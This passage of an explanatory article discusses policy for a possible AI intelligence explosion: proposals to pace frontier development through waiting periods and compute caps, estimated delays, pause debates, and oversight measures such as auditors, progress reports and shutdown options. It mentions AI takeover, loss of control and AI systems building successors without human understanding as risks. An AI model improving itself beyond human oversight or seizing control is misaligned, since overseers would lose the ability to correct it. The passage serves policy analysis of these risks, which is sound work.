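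Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and about three-quarters of the conclusions rested partly on premises that the speaker never stated and the language models supplied. Human coders checked the results for thirty speakers. The result is more believable because an earlier project, which brought opposing experts together for months, also found that they differed mainly over forecasts and causes. That project ended with little agreement.

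Evidence can in principle settle a dispute about forecasts, but the clearest evidence for an intelligence explosion would be the start of one. Williams, who is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, says that none of their arguments is conclusive, so the possibility that they are wrong should weigh heavily in collective decisions. Sceptical forecasts have been badly wrong before. In 2022, forecasters with proven track records gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of achieving a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

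### Buying time

"Pacing" AI development means choosing how fast it goes, whereas a pause stops it, at least for a while. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing. The signatories say competition discourages companies and countries from slowing down alone. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) compares the idea to flattening the curve, but complains that nobody yet knows what it means in practice.

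*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes the most concrete speed limit. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait. This would set a legal minimum for part of the generation time, which is the time each round of self-improvement takes. The rule would have little effect on companies that release new models slowly anyway, and more effect the faster the rounds would otherwise be.

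Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Häggström (2026) considers this hopelessly short in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. In an earlier post, Häggström compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the sensible thing is to stop the car. If an explosion takes six more generations of Claude, as Häggström supposes it might, the waits add up to 84 days. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because researchers can keep working with the previous model while they wait.

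*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the delays using a forecasting model. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates the effect of a different rule, under which companies could use no more than 15 per cent of their compute to make AI more capable. In its example, an unrestricted company uses 64 per cent. The spare chips would go to serving customers and to safety research. Lifland, Larsen and Dean also worked on AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which an international agreement holds back superintelligence until 2040. The last column of the table converts each delay into six-month rounds of repair.

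| Measure | Estimated delay | Extra rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Postponing one large training run by six weeks | 2 to 3 days | Almost none |
| Waiting 14 days before using a new model for AI research | About 4 weeks | 0.15 |
| Waiting 60 to 90 days | 3.5 to 5 months | 0.6 to 0.8 |
| Capping capabilities research at 15 per cent of compute | About a year | 2 |
| Delaying superintelligence from 2027 to 2040 | 13 years | 26 |

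The estimates are very uncertain and refer to slightly different milestones. For the two waiting periods, the milestone is AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. But the estimates differ enough to matter. Amodei's rule gives time for less than one round, although he says a year or two would be valuable. Larsen and Dean think even the year gained from their cap would most likely be too short to prevent a takeover, and they want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

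Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, use the time to negotiate with China, and resume as slowly as possible if the talks failed. He thinks an international agreement is probably necessary because the American lead is much shorter than the many years he thinks alignment needs. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) add in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have less advanced models to copy and steal.

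Delay also means that people die whom advanced AI could have saved. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year, and if advanced AI could save one in twenty of them, each year of delay would mean three million more deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, a year's delay would still save more lives than it lost if it reduced the risk of extinction by even a small amount, anything more than about 0.04 percentage points. But a delay that let a more reckless developer take the lead could raise the risk instead.

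### Can anyone pace an explosion?

Smith increasingly doubts that AI safety discussions should centre on whether an intelligence explosion is near and whether to pace AI progress to prevent one. One difficulty is that pacing may work only while progress is steady. A 60-day wait is useful if each new model is a little better than the last, because testers know roughly what to look for. If one generation brings several years' progress, 60 days may not be enough to understand the new model.

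Christiano worries that weak security adds to the problem. A company that stopped halfway through an explosion would have an extremely valuable model, and the leading companies can't yet reliably protect theirs from theft. If China stole the model, the company could no longer slow progress by holding back. Christiano therefore wants companies to pause progress in algorithms now, until they can secure their models and research secrets.

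But pacing is meant to prevent an explosion rather than manage one already under way. Smith describes the debate in those terms, and Amodei presents the waiting period as a way to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human intervention or understanding.

The current proposals probably wouldn't achieve that aim. A waiting period changes neither λ nor β, and growth can be extremely fast even with a minimum generation time. Lifland estimates that the 60- to 90-day rule would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, which would postpone an explosion but not prevent it. To prevent one, governments would have to impose much tighter limits before the loop became strong, and keep them until the systems were safe enough to continue.

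### Policies for either speed

Governments can impose limits early only if they know how far automation has gone. In a paper for GovAI, Alan Chan and colleagues therefore put visibility first, recommending auditors inside AI companies and compulsory reports on the pace of progress, research spending and the share of research that AI does. Anthropic's figure for the share of AI research work done with only high-level supervision rose from 1 to 26 per cent in the five months to August 2026, so a regulator receiving annual reports could have missed the whole change. Even monthly reports would be slow if a year's worth of advances took a matter of weeks, as in one of the paper's scenarios reported by Olson (2026) in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*.

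Chan and colleagues also want ways to constrain an explosion, including a speed limit on capabilities, isolated computer networks for AI research and the option to shut down dangerous experiments. They recommend emergency plans for cyberattacks, pandemics, mass job losses and loss of control.

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the opposite expectation about speed. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they favour resilience, society's ability to absorb harm and adapt. Their proposals include incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and help for defenders who want to use AI. They warn that if AI turns out to be a normal technology, drastic measures designed for superintelligence could make things worse, for example by concentrating AI in a few companies.

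| Policy | If progress is gradual | If there is an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | Delays benefits and may gain little safety | Could gain the most time, if it starts beforehand |
| Waiting period | Cheap, and allows more testing | Gains weeks or months |
| Auditors and regular reports | Show whether progress is speeding up | Needed to trigger other measures, if reports are frequent |
| Emergency plans and shutdown options | Useful for accidents and attacks | Useful only if ready in advance |
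| Resilience | Grows over the years | Helps only as far as people have already built it |

Auditing, incident reporting, emergency plans and better computer security are worth having at either speed. They are also a small burden compared with a pause, so Erdil and Narayanan could support them for the same reasons as Kokotajlo. A long pause is much harder to justify to someone who expects decades of gradual change, though Christiano's first scenario and gradual disempowerment are dangers at that pace too.

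The research organisation RAND recommends a similar approach for the United States. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) describes RAND's strategy as keeping all options open because nobody knows how the takeoff will unfold. The strategy includes tools for verifying international agreements, expertise in regulation and "break-glass" plans for a crisis. A government can decide later whether to use such tools, but verification equipment may take years to develop, and a hospital may need just as long to replace its vulnerable computers, so work on both has to start before anyone knows how fast AI will improve.
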